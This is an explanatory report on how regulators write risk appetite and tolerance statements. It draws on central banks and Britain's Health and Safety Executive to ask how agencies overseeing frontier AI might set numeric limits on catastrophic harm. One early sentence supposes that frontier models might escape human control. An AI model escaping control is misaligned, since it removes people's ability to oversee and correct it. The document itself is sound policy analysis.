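# Risk appetite statements for agencies that oversee advanced AI

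## What a risk appetite statement is and what a numeric tolerance must contain

A risk appetite statement is a short document that sets out how much risk, and of what kind, an organisation will take in pursuit of its aims. Much of the guidance on writing one comes from financial services, but government departments and regulators write them too. A regulator must also decide how much danger to let the firms it oversees create for other people. Some safety regulators have set a numeric limit on the yearly chance of death, or of a large accident, and will not let an activity continue above it.

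The same question now arises for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models available. These models might help people attack critical infrastructure or acquire biological weapons, or they might escape human control. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would count as intolerable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) observed that companies were mostly defining such thresholds by what a model can do, with no limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. The paper argued that regulators would have the most legitimacy to set that limit.

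### Appetite, tolerance and tolerability

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk a body is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. Risk tolerance is the boundary that risk must not cross, ideally given as a severity, a probability and a period. A tolerability limit is the level of risk above which a regulator will not allow an activity, whatever its benefits, unless the circumstances are exceptional. *Understanding Risk Appetite* (2020), from the Australian government's insurance fund, Comcover, draws much the same distinction between appetite and tolerance. In it, appetite sets the tone for risk-taking in general, while tolerance sets the boundaries and the consequences of overstepping them.

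Other official documents use the words differently. The international vocabulary standard ISO 31073, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines tolerance as "readiness to bear the residual risk", meaning the risk that remains after an organisation has acted to reduce it. Readiness is an attitude and need not involve a boundary. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in *Management's Responsibility for Enterprise Risk Management and Internal Control* (2016), defines tolerance for federal agencies as the amount by which performance may vary from an objective. The US Army's contracting rules repeat that definition in *CC-104 ACE Contracting Risk Tolerance*, and so allow more variation on reporting and compliance than on operations, but they set no limit on harm.

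British officials have changed their terms for risk appetite and tolerance more than once. An older guide, *Managing your risk appetite*, used a single definition, the risk an organisation is prepared to "accept, tolerate, or be exposed to". The first *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021) split this into the level of risk at which an organisation aims to operate (appetite) and the level at which it is willing to operate (tolerance). The second version, the Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021), followed within months. It notes that people often use the two words interchangeably, keeps both definitions, and renames them the "optimal" and "tolerable" risk positions. Officials have since deleted the note as out of date, according to the web page for HM Treasury's *Orange Book*, the government's risk management handbook. The change log govukdiff (2026) dates the deletion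 to 29 July 2026.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates danger from work, explained the word "tolerable" to the public in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). HSE wrote that people who accept a risk take it "pretty well as it is", while people who tolerate one live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and want it reduced further if possible. A tolerability limit is therefore a ceiling, and firms below it must still keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

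### Three things an agency may be stating

An agency's published risk figure may describe the risks the agency accepts in its own work (such as overspending or failing to deliver a service), the harm it will let regulated firms impose on the public, or the proof it requires that a firm has kept within a limit. The Government Finance Function was writing about an organisation's own risks, and HSE was writing about harm to workers and the public. Neither figure specifies how much evidence an inspector should require.

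An example from the AI literature shows what can go wrong when these are confused. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest as a sample tolerance a chance of at most 10% per year that a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They mean it as a limit on harm. If an AI agency copied it into a risk appetite statement without explaining which kind of limit it was, the agency's own managers might read it as an organisational risk, a 10% chance each year that the agency faces a crisis, and respond with contingency plans. Companies might read it as permission, and each might claim the full 10%. Evaluators might read it as a standard of proof and pass any model that they were 90% sure could not help an attacker. If they passed ten such models, they should expect one of them to be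 capable of helping an attacker.

An AI agency's powers determine which of these it can usefully state. In the European Union, the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, so as of December 2026 the statement by Campos and colleagues in early 2025 that the AI industry lacked regulatory oversight is no longer true there. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models with the companies' agreement but has no legal power to order changes or stop a release. In the United States, no federal statute lets an agency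 approve or block a frontier model, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the state sets no limit on the risk itself.

### The parts of a complete tolerance

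HSE defined risk as the probability that a specified undesirable event will occur in a specified period, and concluded that no single quantity can express it. A limit that an outsider could check needs seven parts. The examples in the right-hand column below are invented.

| Part | What the agency must settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | What kind of damage counts | Deaths in one event to which a frontier model contributed |
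| Severity | How much of it | 1,000 or more |
| Probability | How likely it may be | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| Period | Over what time | Any calendar year |
| People exposed | Whose risk counts | Everyone living in the country |
| Unit covered | One model, one company or all of them | All frontier models from all companies together |
| Confidence | How sure the agency must be | 95% |

Choosing which harm to measure is difficult. HSE used death as the measure for every effect of radiation. This made nuclear risks easy to compare with others, but it hid the fact that, by HSE's figures, an accidental death typically shortens life by about 35 years and a radiation-induced cancer by about 15. For AI, Campos and colleagues suggest measuring cyber risks by economic damage and biological risks by casualties. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a described scenario with a probability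 attached. Such scenarios are vaguer, since "damage critical infrastructure" covers both an hour's power cut in one town and a month without electricity across a region.

Many AI companies fall well short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 8% for defining its risk tolerance, and reports no explicit tolerance there, only descriptions of dangerous abilities. One was the ability to guide a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This is a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers set safeguards. It serves as a surrogate measure for a harm too rare or too complex to measure directly, but it includes no probability, period or number of victims. Koessler and colleagues point out that the risk also depends on how many malicious people can use the model,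 how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. Two models with identical test scores can pose very different risks if one is free to download and the other can be used only through a company's filters.

The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a fuller limit for aviation, allowing no more than one failure that would prevent safe flight and landing per billion flight-hours. Campos and colleagues read this as a cap on catastrophic accidents and convert it to one per 114,155 plane-years. That risk is remote for a single aircraft, but a fleet that kept 10,000 aircraft in the air around the clock would, at the limit, have a catastrophic accident about every eleven years, and more often if the limit applied to each type of failure separately.

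A numeric tolerance must also specify whose risk it limits. HSE set its ceiling at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for any member of the public. A public inquiry had proposed capping the average risk to workers at a nuclear plant at 1 in 5,000. HSE declined to make that a standard of tolerability because the average depends on who is counted. Including staff who never go near the radiation lowers the average without making anyone safer.

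HSE changed the unit to which its limit applied. In 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident per 10,000 years would be just tolerable from a whole programme of modern reactors. By 1992 it was applying its limit to each plant, because nobody knew the risks of future designs and competing utilities would propose their stations one at a time. Frontier AI has the same features, but a limit per company lets the total risk grow with the number of companies. If ten companies each impose an independent risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, together they impose a risk of close to 1 in 100.

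Something similar happens over time when a limit covers only marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a chosen baseline. If the baseline is always the previous model, ten releases can each add one percentage point of risk and stay within a one-point limit, while total risk rises by ten points. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers use several baselines, including human performance, their own earlier models and competitors' models. They warn that total risk could rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

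A numeric tolerance must also state how confident the agency needs to be that the risk is below the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and an assessor's best estimate is 1 in 20,000, with a one-in-five chance that the true figure is above the limit. The model passes if the agency looks only at the best estimate, but fails if it requires 95% confidence. A safety margin, which is a required gap between the estimate and the limit, is a cruder way to account for this uncertainty. The confidence requirement probably matters more for AI than for older industries. Koessler and colleagues call present estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

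### Individual risk, societal risk and the FN-curve

Individual risk is the yearly chance that an activity kills or harms one particular person. Societal risk is the yearly chance that a single event kills or harms many people at once. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper on AI risk thresholds, traces the distinction to the risk analyst Chauncey Starr. HSE at first used "societal risk" for the whole range of harm to society, including contaminated land.

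A regulator of catastrophic risk needs both measures, because individual risk can be the same whether people die separately or all at once. If a technology gives each person in a country of 60 million a one-in-a-million chance of death a year, that could mean 60 separate deaths every year or a one-in-a-million chance each year of an event that kills everyone. HSE's ceiling for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year. If that were the only limit on a danger that would kill everyone together, it would permit a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of everyone dying.

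Safety engineers show societal risk on an FN-curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives the yearly frequency, F, of events that kill N *or more* people. Both scales usually go up in multiples of ten. Suppose a plant has three possible accidents:

- 10 deaths, once in 100 years on average
- 100 deaths, once in 1,000 years
- 1,000 deaths, once in 10,000 years

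At N = 10, the curve's value is the sum of all three frequencies, 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0111 a year. At N = 100 it includes only the two larger accidents, 0.0011, and at N = 1,000 only the largest, 0.0001. The curve can never rise as N grows. As a real example, HSE put the worldwide frequency of chemical accidents with 100 or more deaths at about 0.25 a year, or one every four years.

A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph and require the curve to stay below it. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE fixed one point for a single major industrial activity: an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Extending that point into a line means choosing a slope, *a*:

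F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N)^*a*

With *a* = 1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, so the limit for 500 deaths is 1 in 50,000 a year. With *a* = 2, which expresses a special aversion to large disasters, it is 1 in 500,000. At a million deaths, the two slopes give 1 in 100 million and 1 in 2 trillion. HSE never intended its criterion for accidents this large. It warned that the figure applied directly only to major industrial installations and might not hold even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. An AI regulator who used the same line would need a new justification for its slope.

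### From one year to many

A yearly probability can look small and still add up. If the chance of an event is p in each year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − p)^T. The chance of at least one event in T years is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^T

In the infrastructure example, a 10% chance each year means the chance of at least one such attack in ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Multiplying 10% by ten would wrongly give 100%. Multiplication is nearly accurate when the probabilities are small. A chance of 1 in 5,000 each year comes to 0.995% over 50 years, and multiplication gives 1%. The formula can also convert a limit for several years into a yearly one. An agency that wanted to hold the ten-year chance to 10% would need a yearly limit of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%.

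This assumes that p stays the same from year to year, which is doubtful for a technology that changes as fast as AI. If p varies, the risk over several years is 1 minus the product of each year's chance of avoiding the event. If the risk started at 1% and doubled every year, the five-year figure would be 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84), or about 28%. A regulator who measured the risk only in the first year and used the simple formula would have expected 4.9%.

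## How central banks and other agencies write statements about their own risks

Several central banks and bank supervisors publish statements of the risks they will accept in their own work. They grade most of these risks with words such as "low" or "limited". Numbers appear mainly in the indicators that staff use to monitor the risks, and agencies do not always publish these indicators.

### Australia's four levels of appetite

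The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Risk Management Policy* (2025) divides the central bank's risks into six categories (policy, strategic, financial markets, people and culture, operational, and compliance). It splits these into more than 20 narrower types and makes senior staff responsible for each. Most of these types are given one of four levels of risk appetite.

| Level | What the bank undertakes to do | Where it applies |
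|---|---|---|
| High | Take risks for important objectives while managing the downside | Choosing strategies, analysis, innovation |
| Balanced | Pursue opportunities that might cause losses or failures, after weighing costs and benefits | Market risk, recruitment, non-critical technology |
| Limited | Generally avoid such exposure and keep what remains within set tolerances | Cyber-attacks, workplace safety, public trust |
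| None | Avoid any course of action that might expose the bank | Fraud, deliberate lawbreaking |

Grading narrow risks separately gives staff guidance they can act on. The bank has a limited appetite for outages in critical technology and a balanced one for outages elsewhere, so an engineer short of time knows which system to fix first. It has no appetite for deliberate breaches of the law but a limited appetite for accidental ones, which any large organisation will sometimes commit.

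For risks in the "limited" group, the bank promises to reduce its exposure to "as low as reasonably practicable", but it applies the phrase more loosely than British safety law does. The bank will stop when further reductions would take considerable public money that the benefits do not justify. Under British law, a firm must continue until the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

The bank's risk appetite statement leaves out its most important decisions. If interest rates are set badly, people across the country can lose jobs or savings, but a separate Monetary Policy Board is responsible for that risk. The statement covers only how staff carry out the board's decisions. An AI agency could likewise publish a statement that covers its computers, staff and budget but not the risk that it clears a dangerous model.

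The bank monitors its appetite with indicators, each of which has a trigger and a tolerance. The trigger is an early warning, at which staff must act to keep the risk acceptable. The tolerance is the upper limit, at which they must act immediately. The bank wants these to be numbers wherever possible, but the policy does not give the values. A committee of senior managers decides whether a category of risk is outside appetite, even when an indicator has crossed its tolerance. The policy calls this decision a "qualitative assessment" that also considers advice from the risk's owner and progress on repairs. If the committee decides the risk is outside appetite, it monitors the risk until it is back within appetite and alerts more senior people as appropriate.

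The governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia used to approve the policy alone. Since March 2025, a Governance Board has done so, and six of its nine members come from outside the bank's management. The board approved a revised appetite statement in February 2026, according to the bank's *Assessment of the Reserve Bank Information and Transfer System* (2026), a review of the country's main payment system. The bank's *Risk and Compliance Management Framework* (2026) summarises the new version. The appetite for risk in choosing strategies has dropped from high to between limited and balanced. Three of the six categories (financial, operational and strategic) now range from limited to high, so someone who reads only the summary learns very little about how much operational risk the bank will accept.

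### A risk outside appetite

The payment system, known as RITS, settles high-value payments between Australian banks. The central bank aims to keep it available at least 99.95% of the time. For a system that runs around the clock, that would allow about four hours and 20 minutes of outages a year. In October 2022 a technology failure across the bank disrupted the system, and the bank hired the consultancy Deloitte to find out why.

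Deloitte's findings in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Independent Review of the October 2022 Reserve Bank Information and Transfer System* (2023) suggest that a written risk appetite is not enough to control a risk. The bank had identified operational risk as outside its appetite in late 2018, nearly four years before the October 2022 outage, but Deloitte found limited evidence that managers had then done enough about it. A 2019 internal review had traced 62% of errors to incorrect settings on live systems, but managers had not made sure the known weaknesses were fixed. Between July 2021 and December 2022, indicators for staffing, technology resilience, cyber risk and access to systems were outside their targets, and in several months managers set no deadlines for bringing risks back within target.

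The statement helped staff recognize and record that the risk exceeded the bank's appetite, but the breach did not require anyone to act. A regulator that wants its own tolerance to have more effect would have to decide in advance what happens when a risk exceeds it, such as a halt to new projects until the risk is back within tolerance.

RITS is the system the Reserve Bank of Australia runs to settle payments between banks. In June 2026 the bank's payments policy staff, who work separately from the staff who run RITS, were still calling for work to bring the system's operational risk back "within appetite". They wrote in their assessment that the risk had not meaningfully fallen and that some repairs would take until the end of 2027. An outage in January 2026 had begun with a wrongly installed security certificate. Staff had not followed procedures and lacked some of the knowledge they needed,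 and the same problems were the underlying cause of major incidents in 2018 and 2022.

Because of that one outage, RITS will miss its 99.95% target for 2026 however well it runs for the rest of the year. Outsiders can hold the bank to this target, which they cannot do with a "limited" appetite. The target works because the bank can measure downtime every year. An AI agency could set similar targets for its own work, such as how quickly it responds to reports of serious incidents, but it could not check a limit on catastrophes by counting them.

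### New Zealand and the United States

New Zealand's central bank has written a statement for a single programme. The Deposit Compensation Scheme repays each eligible depositor up to NZ$100,000 if a bank or other deposit taker fails, and levies on the industry pay for it. In the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *DCS Risk Appetite Statement* (2025), the bank uses three levels: low, medium and high. It has a low appetite for risks to the scheme's operations, to the collection of levies and to the fund's objectives. (The bank's 1-in-200-year tolerance for a banking collapse is a separate matter, because it concerns the firms that the bank regulates.)

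The bank also says it "will not tolerate" fraud, bribery and corruption, intentional lawbreaking, or departures from the finance minister's funding rules. It acknowledges that such incidents may still happen, and says it will investigate them and close any gaps in its controls. Zero tolerance here is a promise about how the bank will respond to incidents, with no figure for how likely they are.

The most useful sentence in the statement covers the choice staff will face if a bank fails, between paying depositors quickly and taking longer to be surer who is owed what. The central bank has a low appetite for anything that materially hinders prompt payment and a medium appetite for uncertainty about entitlements, so staff know to pay quickly and accept some mistakes. If the statement had graded both risks "low", staff would not know which to put first.

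New Zealand's funding rules required the bank to agree the statement with the Treasury and publish it. The bank's board approved it in October 2024, and the bank must review it every two years, or sooner if circumstances change significantly. Staff report decisions that take the scheme outside its risk appetite, and significant issues go to senior executives and the board. The Treasury receives quarterly and annual reports on the fund's performance, which give an outside body some view of the scheme but would not necessarily reveal every breach of appetite.

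The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its *Enterprise Risk Appetite Statement* (2019) has nine risk categories and an overall appetite of "moderate". The overall appetite was "conservative" in the earlier version that the OCC (2016) announced. The agency defines its levels partly by whether staff may trade an objective off against others. They should prefer not to where appetite is low, and they may in some circumstances where it is moderate. The agency also defines a high level but assigns nothing to it.

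The OCC lists "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, as a low-appetite risk in five of the nine categories. An AI agency has good reason to copy this entry, especially if it relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models. Other entries are too vague to guide anyone. The OCC puts "social issues" and "talent acquisition" under moderate appetite, and a manager could read "talent acquisition" as permission to leave posts empty or as encouragement to hire unusual candidates.

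The OCC's *Comptroller Issues Statement at Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting* (2025) describes work to "reset the risk tolerance for the federal banking system". Here, "risk tolerance" refers to risk in the banks, which the agency's own appetite statement does not cover.

### The British scale

In Britain, the Treasury's *Orange Book* makes each organisation's board responsible for deciding how much risk to take. The Government Finance Function's guidance note, now withdrawn, gave boards a five-level scale with sample wording for 13 categories of risk. Two of the categories are shown below.

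| Level | Legal risk | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Averse | Avoid anything open to challenge, even a challenge that would fail | Generally avoid new systems |
| Minimal | Act only when very sure of winning | Develop only what is essential to protect current operations |
| Cautious | Act when reasonably sure of winning | Consider established, mature systems |
| Open | Accept a problematic challenge if a win is likely and the gain outweighs the harm | Consider new systems that would improve services |
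| Eager | Accept a high chance of losing for exceptional benefits | Treat new technology as a key part of operations |

An AI regulator would need to think hard about the legal column. A developer might sue if the regulator blocked its model, so a regulator averse to legal risk would rarely block anything, which could put the public in more danger.

The guidance advised organisations to set an optimal and a tolerable position for each main risk, and to specify whether a level applied before or after controls. The guidance also helps explain why government statements contain so few numbers. Organisations can write clear statements more easily if they can measure their results in one unit, such as pounds, but public services produce many kinds of value over different periods.

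Officials who wanted to go outside the appetite had to record their reasons and evidence. Where appropriate, they also had to seek a ministerial direction, a formal instruction by which a named minister takes responsibility for a decision. That personal responsibility makes it a stronger check than a committee's judgement. HM Treasury now keeps its further guidance on an internal site open to most public sector employees, so outsiders have less to judge a department's statement against.

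### Checking whether anyone uses the statement

The Government Finance Function expected internal auditors to examine how an organisation developed its risk appetite statement and how managers applied it. Auditors might ask for evidence that the board had agreed the statement, that managers had considered it when making decisions, and that the organisation reviewed it from time to time. They might also ask how much risk the managers had knowingly accepted and how the managers checked that any conditions were met.

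While the Reserve Bank of Australia was repairing known faults in RITS, its internal auditors reviewed only specific issues and the repair programmes. The bank acknowledged that this limited their ability to challenge managers.

Inspectors general, the independent watchdogs attached to US federal agencies, can also examine these statements. The inspector general's office at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, found that the agency had not ensured that its board endorsed the risk appetite statement before publication. The office could not tell whether a senior committee was weighing the agency's remaining risks against its appetite, as it was required to do. It also found that the FDIC did not require its risk committees to document their meetings. Without such records, an auditor would struggle to show that the statement had ever influenced a decision.

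However, keeping records can become the whole point of the exercise. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made this criticism in *The risk management of nothing* (2009), where he argued that an impoverished idea of risk appetite was part of the "intellectual failure" behind the 2008 financial crisis. He objected to risk management that follows the "logic of the audit trail" and does not confront how organisations and their risks are connected, and wrote that the security it provides is limited at best and illusory at worst. He wanted boards and regulators to see risk appetite as the result of a continuing process within an organisation, involving values as much as metrics. According to *Risk appetite of something or nothing?*, an article from Airmic, a British association of risk managers, Power later attacked regulators as well as other organisations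 for "empty statements".

Britain's Government Finance Function advised, in guidance since withdrawn, that an organisation that tolerates a risk outside its appetite without acting on it should consider whether this reveals its "real appetite". It should not redraw the statement to make the risk look acceptable. By that test, Australia's central bank had a larger appetite for operational risk between 2018 and 2022 than it had written down. The written statement was still useful because Deloitte could compare the bank's conduct with it.

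The guidance is less convincing on audit, because most of the evidence it suggests is paperwork. A board can record its approval in the minutes, and managers can add a standard paragraph about appetite to every proposal, without changing any decisions. Auditors would learn more by asking for examples of decisions that the statement changed, such as a delayed project or money moved to a neglected risk.

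### Agencies that oversee AI

It is unclear whether any agency that oversees advanced AI has published its own risk appetite statement. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which describes its main risks in its annual report. The National Audit Office (2025), which audits government departments for Parliament, noted that the department had identified 12 main risks for the following year. Besides listing the risks, an appetite statement would have to set out how much of each the department was prepared to accept.

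The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, wrote in its 2025–26 annual report: "Our risk appetite remains high, as the ARIA Act mandates." Shortly before that, it said it had made "bold revisions" in areas such as AI so that its programmes kept pace with the technology. But ARIA does not oversee AI companies, and its appetite is for the risk that ambitious research will fail. When a project fails, taxpayers lose the grant, whereas an agency that tested AI models with the same appetite for failure could miss a dangerous ability in a model that millions of people then used.

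New Zealand's deposit scheme is a better template for such an agency, because people who test AI models also have to trade speed against certainty. The agency might accept a medium risk of delaying a safe model and only a low risk of clearing a dangerous one. If a test was still inconclusive at the deadline, staff would know to withhold clearance and keep testing. The public would still not know how large a chance of catastrophe the agency would accept.

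## Britain's Health and Safety Executive: limits on tolerable risk and the duty to go further

Central banks' appetite statements cover risks to the banks' own work. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets numerical limits on the danger that firms may create for other people, and has given reasons for each one. An older legal duty also applies to risks below those limits.

### From a nuclear inquiry to a general framework

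The limits grew out of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on England's east coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power stations was tolerable. He thought public opinion should underlie such judgements, but that people had too little information to form a view.

Until then, HSE later wrote, discussion of industrial risk had tended to be left to experts. Many of them thought the numbers were too uncertain, and too difficult for most people to grasp. Others said that the public only wanted to believe there was no risk, and that talking about it would provoke objections. HSE published its first account in February 1988 and all the comments on it that November. Michael Barnes, a senior barrister, then examined the account at a second inquiry, into a proposed station at Hinkley Point,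 and broadly accepted it as clear and accurate. In the 1992 revision, HSE wrote that final judgements about tolerability were "not matters for experts alone" and belonged to the people who had to bear the risks.

In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), HSE extended the approach to all hazards from work. A draft had drawn more than 150 responses, and worries about rail safety and "mad cow disease" had increased demands for regulators to explain themselves. HSE wrote the document to explain its own decisions, and reminded firms that wanted to copy the method that a regulator works in a different context.

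### Three regions

HSE considered three simple rules for deciding how safe is safe enough, and found that none worked in every case. Guaranteeing everyone the same minimum protection can push regulators into planning for unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit on risk and leaves out moral objections. Requiring the best available technology takes no account of cost, and would oblige a furniture maker to keep its workshop as clean as a medicines factory.

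HSE combined all three approaches. It caps individual risk, relies mainly on comparing costs and benefits below that cap, and applies technical standards throughout. The middle region is often called "tolerable if ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable).

| Region | Yearly risk of death for one worker | Yearly risk of death for one member of the public | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The firm must reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
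| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The firm must assess the risk, reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more, but the firm must still take any reasonably practicable measure |

These numbers cover only deaths. HSE also wrote that society regards some risks as unacceptable because their consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". This matters for catastrophic AI harm because even the regulator best known for numeric limits did not think every danger should have one, and some dangers might have to be ruled out entirely.

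### Where the numbers came from

The workers' ceiling of 1 in 1,000 a year is about the risk that HSE reported in 1992 for high-risk groups in relatively risky industries such as mining. HSE described the ceiling as the most that a substantial group of workers could tolerate for a large part of their working lives. Someone who worked at the ceiling for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job.

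The public's limit is ten times lower because others impose the risk on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE had observed that people demand much lower levels of risk when it is imposed on them than when they choose it. The benefits may also go to someone else. For example, a dam endangers the people who live below it, but its electricity may go to people far away.

HSE compared its lower line, an added risk of death of one in a million a year, with the risk of dying from any cause, which it put at about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. The added risk increases that by a ten-thousandth. HSE also pointed out that people readily use gas and electricity and travel by air, which carry this level of risk or more. Electricity kills about one person in a million each year, but it saves many more by powering things like lights, heating and life-support machines.

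The criterion for large accidents comes from HSE's study of the danger that industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, posed to people living nearby. Parliament discussed the reports and, after improvements at the sites, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE used that judgement to set a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident killing 50 or more people. An official advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous goods.

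These numbers are all based on risks that people already lived with or ministers had accepted, not on a theory of how much risk is right. That is a reasonable way to set a limit for a familiar industry, but an AI regulator has no comparable record. It could still follow the procedure used at Canvey Island by publishing an estimate of the present danger, requiring improvements, and asking elected politicians whether they would accept the remaining risk. The resulting number would have some democratic authority, though it would be no more accurate than the estimate behind it.

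HSE is also more willing to advise against new housing near a chemical plant than to require changes at an existing site that is equally risky, because refusing permission for unbuilt homes costs relatively little. The same reasoning would support a stricter limit for AI models before release than after, since withholding a new model usually costs less than withdrawing one that hospitals and businesses already use.

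HSE admitted that its ceilings on risk "rarely bite", because most British industries do much better. In 1999–2000 the yearly risk of a fatal accident was about 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry, 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,000 in construction. Most of the pressure on firms comes from the duty to go further, which applies below the ceilings.

### The duty to go further

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as equivalent to keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, the underlying principle is that those who create risks are responsible for managing them.

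The usual test of whether a business must reduce a risk further comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, and HSE inspectors still use it. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a safety measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant by comparison. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would obviously be proportionate.

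Unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, ALARP can require a measure even when its costs exceed its benefits. The firm must also justify not doing more. HSE's inspectors of major chemical sites reduced the duty to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

In most cases, inspectors compare a firm's precautions with good practice, and nobody calculates anything. Good practice means standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law after discussions with employers, unions, suppliers and others. A firm may use a different method if it can show that the method works at least as well. Good practice is also a minimum, so a firm cannot skip a standard precaution by calculating that the risk is small. Applying the same rule to AI would reduce what a developer could gain from a low risk estimate.

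Under HSE's guidance on ALARP, inspectors cannot insist on every conceivable control and must accept that accidents will sometimes happen even when a firm has done all it should. A precaution does not become compulsory just because a few firms have adopted it. Under that rule, if one AI developer introduced unusually strict security, its competitors would not have to match it until the regulator had evaluated the measures and recognised them as good practice. An AI regulator would therefore need enough technical staff to make such decisions quickly.

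### How much a firm must spend

When good practice does not settle the matter, a firm can compare the cost of a measure with the deaths it would prevent. The most the firm must spend is

people exposed × years × yearly risk removed × value of preventing one death × disproportion factor

Suppose 100 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year, and a measure that lasts 20 years would halve it. The measure removes a risk of 1 in 20,000 per person per year, so the expected number of deaths prevented is

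100 × 20 × 1/20,000 = 0.1

Officials value preventing one death by adding up the benefit of small reductions in risk across many people that together amount to one death prevented. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, put this value at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that figure, preventing 0.1 deaths is worth £165,000.

The disproportion factor is how many times greater than the benefit the cost of a safety measure must be before a firm can refuse it. HSE assumed a minimum of 1 in the tolerable region and reported a suggested maximum of 10, with higher factors for higher risks. It acknowledged that it was "still unclear" how the factor should rise between those points.

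| Disproportion factor | Most the firm must spend |
|---|---|
| 1 | £165,000 |
| 3 | £495,000 |
| 10 | £1,650,000 |

If the 100 people are neighbours of the plant, their risk is at the limit for the public and the factor should be close to 10. The firm must then take a measure that costs £1 million. If they are workers, the same risk is a tenth of their limit and the factor might be 3, so the firm could refuse. The value of preventing a death has risen with prices since 2008. At an illustrative £2.5 million today, a factor of 10 would require the firm to spend up to £2.5 million. A full calculation would also discount future costs and benefits, and might add savings such as avoided clean-up.

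The duty weakens as the risk falls. If the firm adopts the measure and then finds another that would halve the remaining risk, the second measure would prevent only 0.05 deaths over 20 years. Even with a factor of 10, the firm would not have to spend more than £825,000 on it.

The result is only as reliable as the estimate of risk. Suppose a safety measure would halve the yearly chance of a developer's AI model contributing to a disaster that kills 1,000 people. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the measure prevents 0.05 expected deaths a year, and with a factor of 10 the developer must spend up to £825,000 a year on it. If the chance is 1 in 100, the limit is £82.5 million a year. An inspector and a developer who disagreed this much about the danger could reach opposite conclusions about whether the measure is required, even if both did the arithmetic correctly.

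### Limits that guide and limits that bind

HSE called its tolerability figures "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense". They are not law, and the legal test is whether a firm has done what was reasonably practicable. HSE also acts on some risks in the range it classes as broadly acceptable. In the late 1990s the average yearly risk of death from gas was in that range, at about 1 in 1.5 million. HSE still took firm action because some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks and endangering their tenants, many of whom were young.

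Limits on large accidents were weaker still. In its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, HSE told inspectors that its policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based", meaning that many people might die together but no individual's own risk was too high. In those cases, operators were to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily. So the HSE number that most resembles a limit on catastrophe, and that later writers have tried to extend to AI, had little force even for chemical plants. An AI regulator that wanted to enforce such a limit would need explicit legal power to do so.

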